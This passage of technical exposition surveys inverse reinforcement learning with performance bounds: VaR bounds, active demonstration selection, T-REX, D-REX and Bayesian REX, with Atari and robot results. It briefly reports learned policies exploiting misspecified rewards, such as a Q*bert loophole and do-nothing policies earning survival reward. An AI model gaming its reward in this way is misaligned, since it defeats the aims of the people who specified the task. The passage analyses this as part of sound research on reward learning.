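The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last. That policy spends most of its time in one lane, while the demonstrator used all three, and the lane features are active far more often than the collision feature. The largest difference in feature counts was therefore in the lane features. A reward based only on lanes would give the driver no reason to steer around cars. Such a reward is unlikely given the demonstration, so it has little effect on the VaR bound.

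Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward made red only slightly worse, and the best policy for that reward crossed red cells. A hill-climbing algorithm started from that policy and repeatedly changed the action in one cell, each time choosing the change that lowered the 99% value at risk the most. The final policy avoided the red cells.

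### What the two percentages mean

With α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the method gives a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile of policy loss. The quantile level is a probability over reward functions, given the demonstrations, the prior and the softmax model. The confidence level covers only the error from estimating that quantile with a finite number of samples, which a user can reduce by spending more computing time to draw more samples. Using 100,000 samples instead of 1,000 moves the bound from the 96.1st percentile of the sampled losses to the 95.1st. Only more demonstrations or a more informative prior can reduce uncertainty over the reward.

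Neither percentage accounts for the possibility that the softmax model is wrong. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. With c between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still smaller than the worst-case bound. With c = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values in that range, from 25 to 500, for expert demonstrators.

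For example, suppose the parcel robot's owner always means to take the dry route, but on one trip in five she gets distracted and walks over the wet tiles. With c = 50, choices in a ratio of four to one imply a gap in return of ln(4)/50, or about 0.03, while the true gap is 0.08. As trips accumulate, the posterior and the bound on the wet route's loss both settle around 0.03, so more data makes the user more confident in a bound that is too low. With c = 10, the implied gap is 0.14, so the bound is loose but valid.

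A cautious user can therefore choose a low c and accept a looser bound, but has to know roughly how often the demonstrator errs. Brown and Niekum left tuning c to future work.

### Choosing demonstrations and knowing when to stop

A robot can also use a bound on its loss to work out where it needs help. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, computed the value at risk separately for each starting state and asked the demonstrator what to do in the state where it was highest. The process stops when the highest value falls below a threshold. In one grid with a barrier, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. Another method, which asks people to criticise whole trajectories chosen by expected information gain, learned more per question but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared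 with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

The state with the highest risk is not always the best one to ask about, because the risk may come from a later decision. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two successive choices. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other −10. The learner does not know which action is better in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risk is highest in the first state because it includes the risk from the second choice. Asking about the first state lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second lowers it to 1.

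Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the question that should reveal most about where the current policy errs. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of questions needed for the posterior probability of a loss below ε to reach 1−δ, assuming that the user knows the demonstrator's c. This was the first such guarantee for imperfect demonstrators, but the bound is very loose. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, c = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. In their experiment on grids of that size, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the target within 50 questions. The older risk-aware method did worse on these grids, but roughly matched the new one on smaller grids where the robot could start anywhere.

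*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses the bound mainly to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. It divides the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random, so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The robot stops when the 95% value at risk of this ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.3. For a threshold of 0.1 in grids with four features, Abbeel and Ng's formula would require about 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's about 3.7 million.

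Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations. It often stopped too early, because consecutive demonstrations can repeat the same information. The second stops when the policy reproduces every action in a held-out set of demonstrations. It identified good policies about as reliably as the VaR rule, but in the grid and driving tasks the VaR rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations.

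They also tested the rules with 11 people. In the grid task, the VaR rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states, compared with 45% and 64% for the alternatives. Participants gave its policies the highest average rating, 4.31 out of 5, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 14% of their demonstrations in that task were suboptimal. In simulation, the rule wrongly declared success less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. These results are encouraging for modest amounts of human error, but ratings from 11 people are weak evidence that a 95% bound holds 95% of the time.

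### The cost of each sample

All of these methods inherit the main practical drawback of Bayesian IRL, the need to find an optimal policy for every reward considered. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured how long Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes per effective sample, counting samples in a way that adjusts for the similarity between successive ones. It took 0.86 seconds in a grid of 9 cells, 9 seconds with 36 cells and 246 seconds with 144. At 246 seconds each, 1,000 effective samples take almost three days.

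Bajgar and colleagues reduced the 246 seconds to 0.77 by reversing the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes the optimal action values Q first and derives the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state. This takes one subtraction per state and action, whereas going from rewards to action values means solving the whole decision problem. It also gives the best policy's return under each sampled reward, which step 2 of Brown and Niekum's method requires. But in simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours.

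Variational methods are faster because they fit a distribution of a fixed shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. One such method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes on the same control tasks. But in a nine-cell grid, its distribution was so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it. A value at risk computed from such a distribution could be far too low. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported a similar problem with a variational method, whose uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing questions.

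In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) attribute AVRIL's narrowness to its use of a single estimate of the action values. Their own method also models the uncertainty in those values, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, including in two Atari games. It approximates the posterior with Gaussian distributions, which are symmetric, whereas the posterior that ValueWalk found for the obstacle in the nine-cell grid was strongly skewed. A Gaussian can match the mean of a skewed distribution and still misplace its 95% quantile, so computing a VaR bound requires a more accurate approximation than finding a policy that maximises average return.

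In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown (2020) called the 2018 method sample-efficient but computationally inefficient for complex, high-dimensional tasks. He turned to ranked demonstrations to learn a reward with less computation, and he and colleagues later computed the same kind of quantile from a posterior based on preferences.

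## 2019: ranked demonstrations and the conditions for beating the demonstrator

Ranked demonstrations offered a way to avoid both the heavy computation of Bayesian IRL and the tendency of earlier methods to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. If a person can rank several poor attempts, a learner can infer what the better ones have more of and pursue it further than any of them did. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation).

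### A reward that explains a ranking

T-REX starts from a set of trajectories that someone has ranked from worst to best. It uses the states but not the demonstrator's actions, so a video of a game is enough. A neural network assigns a predicted reward to each state, and the predicted return R̂ of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards. Training minimises

L = −Σ log [ exp(R̂(B)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))) ]

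where the sum runs over all pairs in which B ranks above A. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers B, so this is maximum likelihood with a neural network in place of a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the parcel robot's owner ranks the dry route above the wet one. If the network predicts returns of 2 for the dry route and 3 for the wet one, it gives her ranking a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Swapping the two predictions raises the probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. Christiano and colleagues had used the same kind of loss in 2017, but they collected thousands of comparisons while the policy was training, whereas T-REX needs only a ranking made beforehand.

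Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues therefore created 6,000 training pairs per game by cutting random snippets of 50 to 100 observations from pairs of trajectories. They labelled the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as better, although some of these labels are wrong because a good game can include stretches of bad play. The snippet from the better game also had to start no earlier than the other one, which encourages the network to give higher rewards to later stages of play and so assumes that getting further is good.

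Learning the reward is now a classification problem of predicting which of two snippets has the better label. The algorithm does not have to solve a decision problem or know how actions change the state. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward only after the reward is finished. T-REX therefore trains a single policy, whereas Bayesian IRL needs one for every candidate reward. The all-zero reward gives every comparison a probability of one half, so it fits the ranking worse than any reward that predicts the ranking well. *TROFI* (2025) still uses T-REX's loss and partial trajectories to add rewards to a fixed dataset.

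### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

To obtain demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on each game's true score and saved copies at intervals, before it became good. They recorded 12 demonstrations per game and ranked them by true score. The reward network's input was the screen with the score and number of lives hidden. In a second experiment, crowd workers watched pairs of the same recordings and judged which player did better. Brown and colleagues collected six labels per pair, kept the most common one, and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "not sure".

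| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

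With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. With crowd labels, it beat the best demonstration in five. The paper's main text gives the accuracy of these labels as 63% to 88%, but that range leaves out Enduro. Neither of the two imitation methods that Brown and colleagues ran for comparison beat the best demonstration in any game.

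T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 points to 4,210 in the last. But it did worse than the best novice in Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360).

Three simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible. T-REX learned from the nine worst trajectories of a robot called HalfCheetah, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, and the resulting policy covered 46.9. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1, so a learner can travel almost four times as far as its best demonstration and still have a large policy loss. T-REX did worse than its best demonstration on a four-legged robot called Ant, covering 7.3 after learning from 40 demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6.

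For each Atari score, Brown and colleagues ran training three times and reported the run with the highest true score. Someone who needs to learn the reward has no true score to choose by, so these figures overstate what they should expect from a single run.

### Hero, Pong and Q*bert

Brown and colleagues compared the returns predicted by T-REX's learned reward with the true returns, including for play much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five of the eight games and poorly in Hero, Pong and Q*bert. T-REX's outcomes in those three games differed greatly, so poor agreement does not reliably show in advance which tasks it will fail on.

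In Hero the policy scored zero. In Pong the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner or loser, which was enough to improve on the best demonstration, a six-point loss. In Q*bert the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board. No demonstration showed this trick, so it is hard to attribute the score to a reward that had captured the demonstrator's aims.

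Label accuracy was no better at predicting success. T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with 63% of the crowd labels correct, but failed on Hero and Pong with almost 80% correct. In Q*bert, replacing the true ranking with crowd labels that were wrong a quarter of the time doubled the score. In a test on a one-legged robot called Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, but this threshold does not apply to the Atari games.

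Brown and colleagues suggest that Hero, like Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, is hard because it combines a maze with several objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025) also lists Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as long games for which T-REX struggles to learn good rewards. A user could now treat mazes and long tasks as warning signs. But researchers found this pattern by checking the true scores afterwards, and it doesn't explain the failure on Ant, a task that only requires running forward.

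### Making rankings out of noise

Ranking takes time, and many existing sets of demonstrations have no ranking. Later in 2019, in the paper on better-than-demonstrator imitation learning, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), which makes its own ranking:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. This is called behavioural cloning.
2. Run the cloned policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of ε, it takes a random action with probability ε.
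3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on that reward.

Features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, and those that become rarer are probably good. Features equally common at all noise levels probably don't matter. The method assumes that the cloned policy performs better than random actions and that adding noise makes it worse.

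Brown and colleagues used one demonstration and 20 noise levels for the simulated robots, with five runs at each level. For the Atari games, they used ten demonstrations and five noise levels, with 20 runs at each level. They also trained a policy on a reward of +1 for every time step, to check whether D-REX had learned more than how to keep the game going.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of +1 per step |
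|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without any human rankings. The exception was Pong, where it lost by an average of 9.5 points although the demonstrator usually won. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. These results are again from the best of three training runs.

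The last column shows that in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a reward that contains no information about the demonstrations also beats the best of them, so a weak demonstrator can be easy to beat. The results in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX learned something about the task. In those games a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, so an agent learns almost nothing from a reward for survival.

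Without intervention from its designers, D-REX often learned a small reward for staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this adds some domain knowledge, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky tasks.

D-REX's worst score in 20 runs was better than the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven Atari games, for example 2,916 against 900 in Beam Rider. In Pong it was −21, the lowest possible score, against −5. The worst of 20 runs is a weak substitute for a bound, because if the runs are independent, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of being the worst so far.

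### When noise does not make a policy worse

The only high-probability claim in the D-REX paper concerns the ranking. Brown and colleagues state that, with high probability, a noisier copy of the cloned policy has a lower expected return. Their argument assumes that every state has exactly one best action, that there are many actions to choose from, and that the cloned policy picks the best one with the same probability β everywhere. They also treat the states visited as independent. At noise level ε, the expected share of wrong actions is then

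1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.6, this share is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the actual share in a long trajectory is very likely to be close to the expected one.

This result concerns the number of wrong actions, whereas the claim is about returns. A policy can make fewer mistakes and still earn a lower return, because some mistakes reduce the return much more than others. Brown and colleagues' own experiments include a case where noise helps. A cloned policy without any randomness often got stuck, for example by failing to release a new ball in Breakout, so they set the lowest noise level for Atari at 2%. Even a perfect ranking of the noisy policies would not bound the loss of the policy that D-REX produces.

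Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. It therefore treats levels of 0%, 1% and 100% the same as 0%, 50% and 100%. With one trajectory at each level, minimising the loss places the middle return halfway between the other two in both cases. Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained agents in ten tasks and found that performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, whose position and steepness depended on the task. A fitted S-curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

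Their own method estimates this curve and trains the reward to match it. They compared the two methods on three simulated robots:

| Robot | Correlation of D-REX's reward with true reward | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | Chen and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

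The correlations are averages over five learned rewards. For Hopper the average was about zero, and the D-REX policy still beat the best demonstration. But Chen and colleagues trained each policy on whichever of the five rewards correlated best with the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. Their method also must assume a shape for the curve, and according to *SPLASH!*, fitting a user-specified function may introduce its own bias.

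Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that performance falls steadily with noise, which they say may not hold in more complex domains. They start with data from several demonstrators of unknown skill, and treat each person's data as a mixture of actions from the same optimal policy and the same poor policy, with only the proportions differing. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Since better demonstrators contribute more of the optimal actions, these predictions contain information about which actions are optimal. The algorithm alternates between scoring the actions and estimating each person's share of good ones, and an expert checks about five labels to make sure good and bad aren't swapped. A policy then trains on the scores, which the algorithm keeps updating as the policy reaches new states. T-REX and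 D-REX keep the reward fixed at this stage, so it can be wrong about states missing from the demonstrations.

In one test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data came from the optimal policy. For Ant, the learned policy scored 5,932, against 6,766 for the optimal policy and 1,266 for the poor one. The result is impressive, but Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing two policies, exactly as their method assumes. The data also contained optimal behaviour, so the learner had to find it rather than go beyond every demonstration. They did not run T-REX or D-REX on the same data. They prove that maximising the scores recovers the optimal policy if the scores are exact and no policy can gain by concentrating on a few high-scoring actions. Like the theory behind D-REX, this theorem replaces one assumption about the data with others that a user can't easily check.

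### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also asked when a policy trained on an imperfect reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. Let the learned reward be linear, w·φ(s), with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the error. Write μ\* for the feature counts of the best policy under the true reward, and μ̂ for those of the learned policy. The learned policy's loss is then

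w·(μ\* − μ̂) + (discounted errors under the best policy) − (discounted errors under the learned policy)

The first term is at most the largest difference in any single feature count, by the same argument as the worst-case bound of 2018. Call this difference D. If the error in any state is at most E in size, each discounted sum of errors lies between −E/(1−γ) and E/(1−γ), so the two sums differ by at most twice E/(1−γ). Therefore

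policy loss ≤ D + 2E/(1−γ)

The demonstrations also fall short of the best policy. If their average shortfall is greater than the right-hand side, the learned policy must have a higher expected return than the demonstrations have on average. This is Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper. (The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign in front of the second term, but the plus sign in the theorem is correct.)

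With γ = 0.99 and E = 0.01, the second term is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. If D is 1, the demonstrations must fall short by more than 3. A shortfall of 10 guarantees an improvement of at least 7, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a shortfall of 2.5. Small errors matter more in longer tasks because the second term grows with γ. At γ = 0.999, the same error of 0.01 per state raises it to 20. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is bad. This fits the HalfCheetah result, where T-REX easily beat poor demonstrations but still fell far short of the best policy.

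A user can't check the condition, because all three quantities in it depend on the true reward. The demonstrator's shortfall is the gap between her return and that of the best policy under the true reward, and D requires that policy's feature counts. E is the largest error in any state, including states that nobody has visited. A user could do without D if the reinforcement learning found the best policy for the learned reward. In that case w·μ̂ is at least w·μ\*, the first term cannot be positive, and the loss is at most 2E/(1−γ). E would still be unknown. Tien and colleagues' feeding task, in which the spoon moved past the mouth, shows that high accuracy on comparisons does not limit E.

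The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the true reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the learned reward is exactly half of it. Both have the same best policy, so training on the learned reward can produce an optimal policy. But the error reaches 0.5, and with γ = 0.99 the second term is 100, as large as the gap between the best and worst returns any policy could get. The scale of a reward learned from rankings depends partly on incidental details of training, so the theorem can realistically provide no guarantee for a perfectly good policy. In practice, T-REX succeeded in Pong and Q*bert with rewards that matched the true returns poorly.

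Theorem 1 guarantees improvement whenever its condition holds, with no failure probability δ. Unlike Abbeel and Ng, Brown and colleagues do not calculate how much data would make their condition likely to hold.

### How rankings narrow down the reward

Instead, they studied how quickly rankings rule out wrong rewards. With a linear reward, a preference for trajectory B over trajectory A means that

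w·(μ_B − μ_A) > 0

The weights that satisfy one comparison form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface through the origin. Each further comparison adds another half-space, and the true weights must lie where they all overlap. Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of this overlap, counting only weight vectors of length at most 1.

Their Proposition 1 shows by example that a ranking can rule out rewards that fit an optimal demonstration. For the parcel robot, the weights (1, 0, −0.5) for deliveries, steps and wet tiles give the dry route a return of 1, and give both the wet route and staying at the door a return of 0. These weights fit a demonstration of the dry route perfectly, but the ranking "dry, wet, stay" rules them out because it places the wet route above staying. The ranking does not specify how much better the wet route is, so weights that make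 the difference tiny would still fit.

A ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the best policy (Proposition 2). The ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, and the extra comparisons among the others can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged. For the parcel robot, knowing that the dry route is best leaves 37% of the possible weight vectors, and the full ranking leaves 28%. But T-REX normally works with a dozen poor trajectories and no optimal one, and the proposition does not establish whether ranking those is more informative than one expert demonstration.

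Corollary 1 gives a rate. To remove x% of the ambiguity, it is enough to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random half-space constraints. For x = 99 this is 6.6, so about seven comparisons are enough, and ten remove 99.9%. To derive this, Brown and colleagues treat the possible rewards as a finite list and assume that each random comparison rules out, on average, half of the wrong rewards that remain. After seven comparisons, 1/2⁷ of them are left, or 0.8%.

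The result depends mostly on the assumption that each comparison rules out half of the remaining rewards. If the eighth comparison does so, then half of the rewards that remained after the seventh predict it wrongly. A learner that has removed 99% of the ambiguity and picks one of the remaining rewards at random is therefore no better than a coin toss at predicting the next comparison.

When the remaining rewards predict new comparisons well, each comparison rules out fewer of them. With two features and comparisons whose directions are uniformly random, the average share of weight vectors left after k comparisons is 1/(k+1). Seven comparisons leave 12.5% on average, and it takes 99 comparisons to remove 99%. With many features, each early comparison removes about half of the remaining weight vectors, because most wrong vectors are almost perpendicular to the true one and agree with it on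 about half of all comparisons.

A small volume also does not imply a small loss. If the parcel robot's owner compares only routes that deliver the parcel, her answers can shrink the volume to 1% without ruling out the weights that keep the robot at the door, (−10, −1, −1.5) rescaled to fit. Real demonstrations are closer to this case than to random half-spaces, since they usually come from one person or one training run. D-REX's noisy trajectories add variety, but Brown and colleagues call this a heuristic and don't prove that it produces random constraints.

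### Correct comparisons and a wrong reward

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a small case in which every comparison is correct and T-REX still learns the wrong reward. There is one decision with three actions, the first worth 1 and the other two worth 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others take the first action, say, 5% of the time (a value for which the proof works) and the second action otherwise. A fourth always takes the third action. In the data, each of the first three demonstrators is correctly ranked above the fourth.

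Kim and colleagues require the learned rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The reward that best fits the comparisons then assigns 1 to the second action and 0 to the rest, because two of the three comparisons favour demonstrators who nearly always take the second action. One comparison favours the demonstrator who always takes the first action, and none compares the first action with the second. A policy trained on this reward earns 0, while the demonstrators earn 0.275 on average and one of them is perfect. The same objection applies to D-REX, because it learns its reward with the same loss.

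The result depends partly on the requirement that the rewards sum to 1, which means that a higher reward for one action leaves less for the other. A neural network could give both a high reward. But even a mild penalty on the squares of the rewards, a common way of preventing overfitting, makes the second action look best in this example. One direct comparison between the first two demonstrators' behaviour would provide evidence against the error, so the example mainly shows the danger of gaps in the data.

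Kim and colleagues propose keeping every reward that fits the demonstrations instead of picking the most likely one. The user sets a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best policy, and the method discards any reward under which a demonstrator exceeds that limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. They tested this on grids with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The optimal policy's loss under the reward they selected fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while for a maximum-entropy method it stayed at about 0.55. The approach needs no ranking and no model of how people make errors, but it can discard the true reward if the user sets a limit that is too strict.

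T-REX and D-REX return a single reward and do not show how different the other plausible rewards are. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the data, five for T-REX and three for D-REX, but they averaged the predictions and did not use the disagreement between them to estimate risk. T-REX's loss made it practical to compute a posterior over rewards, because it can score any candidate reward against the ranking without solving a decision problem. Bayesian REX used the loss in this way in 2020.

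## 2020 and 2021: performance bounds from many plausible rewards

In 2020 Brown and colleagues extended bounds on a policy's performance to tasks that an agent learns from video. Their method, Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), draws many plausible rewards from a ranking of demonstrations and calculates how well a policy would perform under each.

They call the problem high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. The user has a set of demonstrations D and a policy π, and wants to compute a number ĝ for which

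P( g(π, R\*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R\* is the true reward and g is any measure of performance. Brown and colleagues use the expected return, so ĝ is a lower bound on return rather than an upper bound on policy loss. Bounding the loss would require computing the best policy's return under every sampled reward, which they wanted to avoid. A policy can therefore have a high lower bound and still perform far worse than the best policy.

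Bayesian REX treats the demonstrations as fixed and the true reward as uncertain, so the 95% in its performance bounds is a probability over rewards, given the data and the prior.

### From ten hours per sample to five minutes for 100,000

For an Atari game, Brown and colleagues put the cost of Bayesian IRL at more than ten hours of training per sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. Bayesian REX avoids this by scoring each reward with the Bradley–Terry model, as T-REX does. The method has five steps:

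1. Pre-train the features. A neural network turns four successive screen images into 64 numbers, φ(s). It learns from the demonstrations by predicting the action between two states, the features of later states, the number of steps between two states, the original image and the ranking.
2. Freeze the network. The reward is now w·φ(s), and only the 64 weights in w are unknown. Add up the features along each demonstration and store the totals.
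3. Sample the weights with a Markov chain, rescaling each proposed w to length 1 and scoring it by the prior and the probabilities of the ranked pairs.
4. Run the policy 100 times and average its total features to estimate its feature counts μ.
5. Multiply every sampled w by μ, sort the resulting returns, and report the δ-quantile. With δ = 0.05, 5% of the sampled returns lie below it.

With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, computing the returns for a new proposal takes 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples from 66 comparisons in about five minutes on a laptop, without using a graphics processor. Evaluating a policy also takes little computation, because the same estimate of μ can be used for every sampled reward.

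### An example with two features

Suppose a game has two features, points scored and minutes survived, and the user starts with four equally likely weight vectors. In each of three comparisons, the preferred demonstration scored one more point and lasted one minute longer. Under the weights (0.6, 0.8), its return is higher by 1.4, so each choice has probability 0.80 and all three together have probability 0.52.

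The user wants to evaluate two policies. One plays the game and scores 4 points in 3 minutes. The other does nothing and survives for 20 minutes without scoring.

| Weights (points, minutes) | Probability of the three choices | Posterior | Return of playing | Return of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.52 | 32% | 4.8 | 16 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.52 | 32% | 5.0 | 12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.39 | 25% | 4.0 | 0 |
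| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.17 | 10% | 1.4 | −12 |

Doing nothing has a higher average return than playing, 7.8 against 4.3. But its 5% quantile is −12, against 1.4 for playing, because there is still a 10% probability that survival is bad in itself.

More comparisons of the same kind remove this protection. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the user always prefers the demonstration with more points. After 25 such comparisons, the last two rows together have less than 5% of the posterior probability. The 5% quantiles are then 12 for doing nothing and 4.8 for playing, while the true returns are 0 and 4, so both bounds are false. The Bradley–Terry model gives a higher likelihood to weights that widen the gap between the two demonstrations' returns, and in these data a positive weight on survival always widens that gap. Only a comparison that separates points from survival can correct the error.

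### Scores in five Atari games

Brown and colleagues used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, again ranked by true score. They trained one policy on the posterior's average reward function and another on its most probable reward function.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
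| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Every policy beat the best demonstration, although one beat it by only six points in Seaquest. In Enduro, one policy scored more than three times as much as the other, even though the two rewards came from the same posterior. Each score is an average over 30 games, which accounts for luck within a game but not for differences between training runs.

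In 100 random grids of 6 by 6 cells, where Bayesian IRL is computationally feasible, Brown and colleagues could also measure policy loss. With 20 ranked trajectories of random behaviour, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.006. Bayesian IRL had an average loss of 0.009 with 20 optimal demonstrations and 3.078 with the random trajectories. With only two trajectories, which give a single comparison, Bayesian REX did far worse than Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations (1.779 against 0.044). Rankings can therefore make up for poor demonstrations, but only if there are enough rankings.

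### Policies that do nothing

To test the bounds, Brown and colleagues trained a policy on each game's true score and saved four copies at different stages, from A (worst) to D (best). They noticed that better policies also survived longer, so a learned reward might measure only how long a policy survived. To check for this, they added a policy that never acts.

| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | 5% quantile | True score |
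|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 339 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
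| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the quantile worked as intended. The do-nothing policy lasts almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops the game. Its predicted reward per step is about a twelfth of policy A's, but it survives 73 times as long, so it has the highest average predicted return in the group. A slightly negative reward per step would also add up over that many steps, and the posterior gave this possibility enough probability to bring the quantile down to −1,557.

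In Breakout, the quantile ranked the policy that did nothing above policy A, which scored points, and ranked the policy that scored 401 points last. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations were too weak to judge such good play. The best demonstration scored 32, and none reached the upper layers of bricks, so the posterior could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones. The researchers then added one game by each of the two misjudged policies, ranking the 401-point game above all 12 demonstrations and the do-nothing game below them. This corrected the order, with quantiles of 289.1 for the 401-point policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy.

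Seaquest was worse, because the do-nothing policy had a bound 33 times as high as the best policy's. Adding one ranked segment of inactivity reduced that bound to −578.2. These corrections take little effort, but they worked because the researchers already suspected the do-nothing policy and ranked an example of it. A user who watches a policy do nothing for 3,000 steps has little need for a posterior to reject it. The extra ranking is more useful for judging policies the user has not watched.

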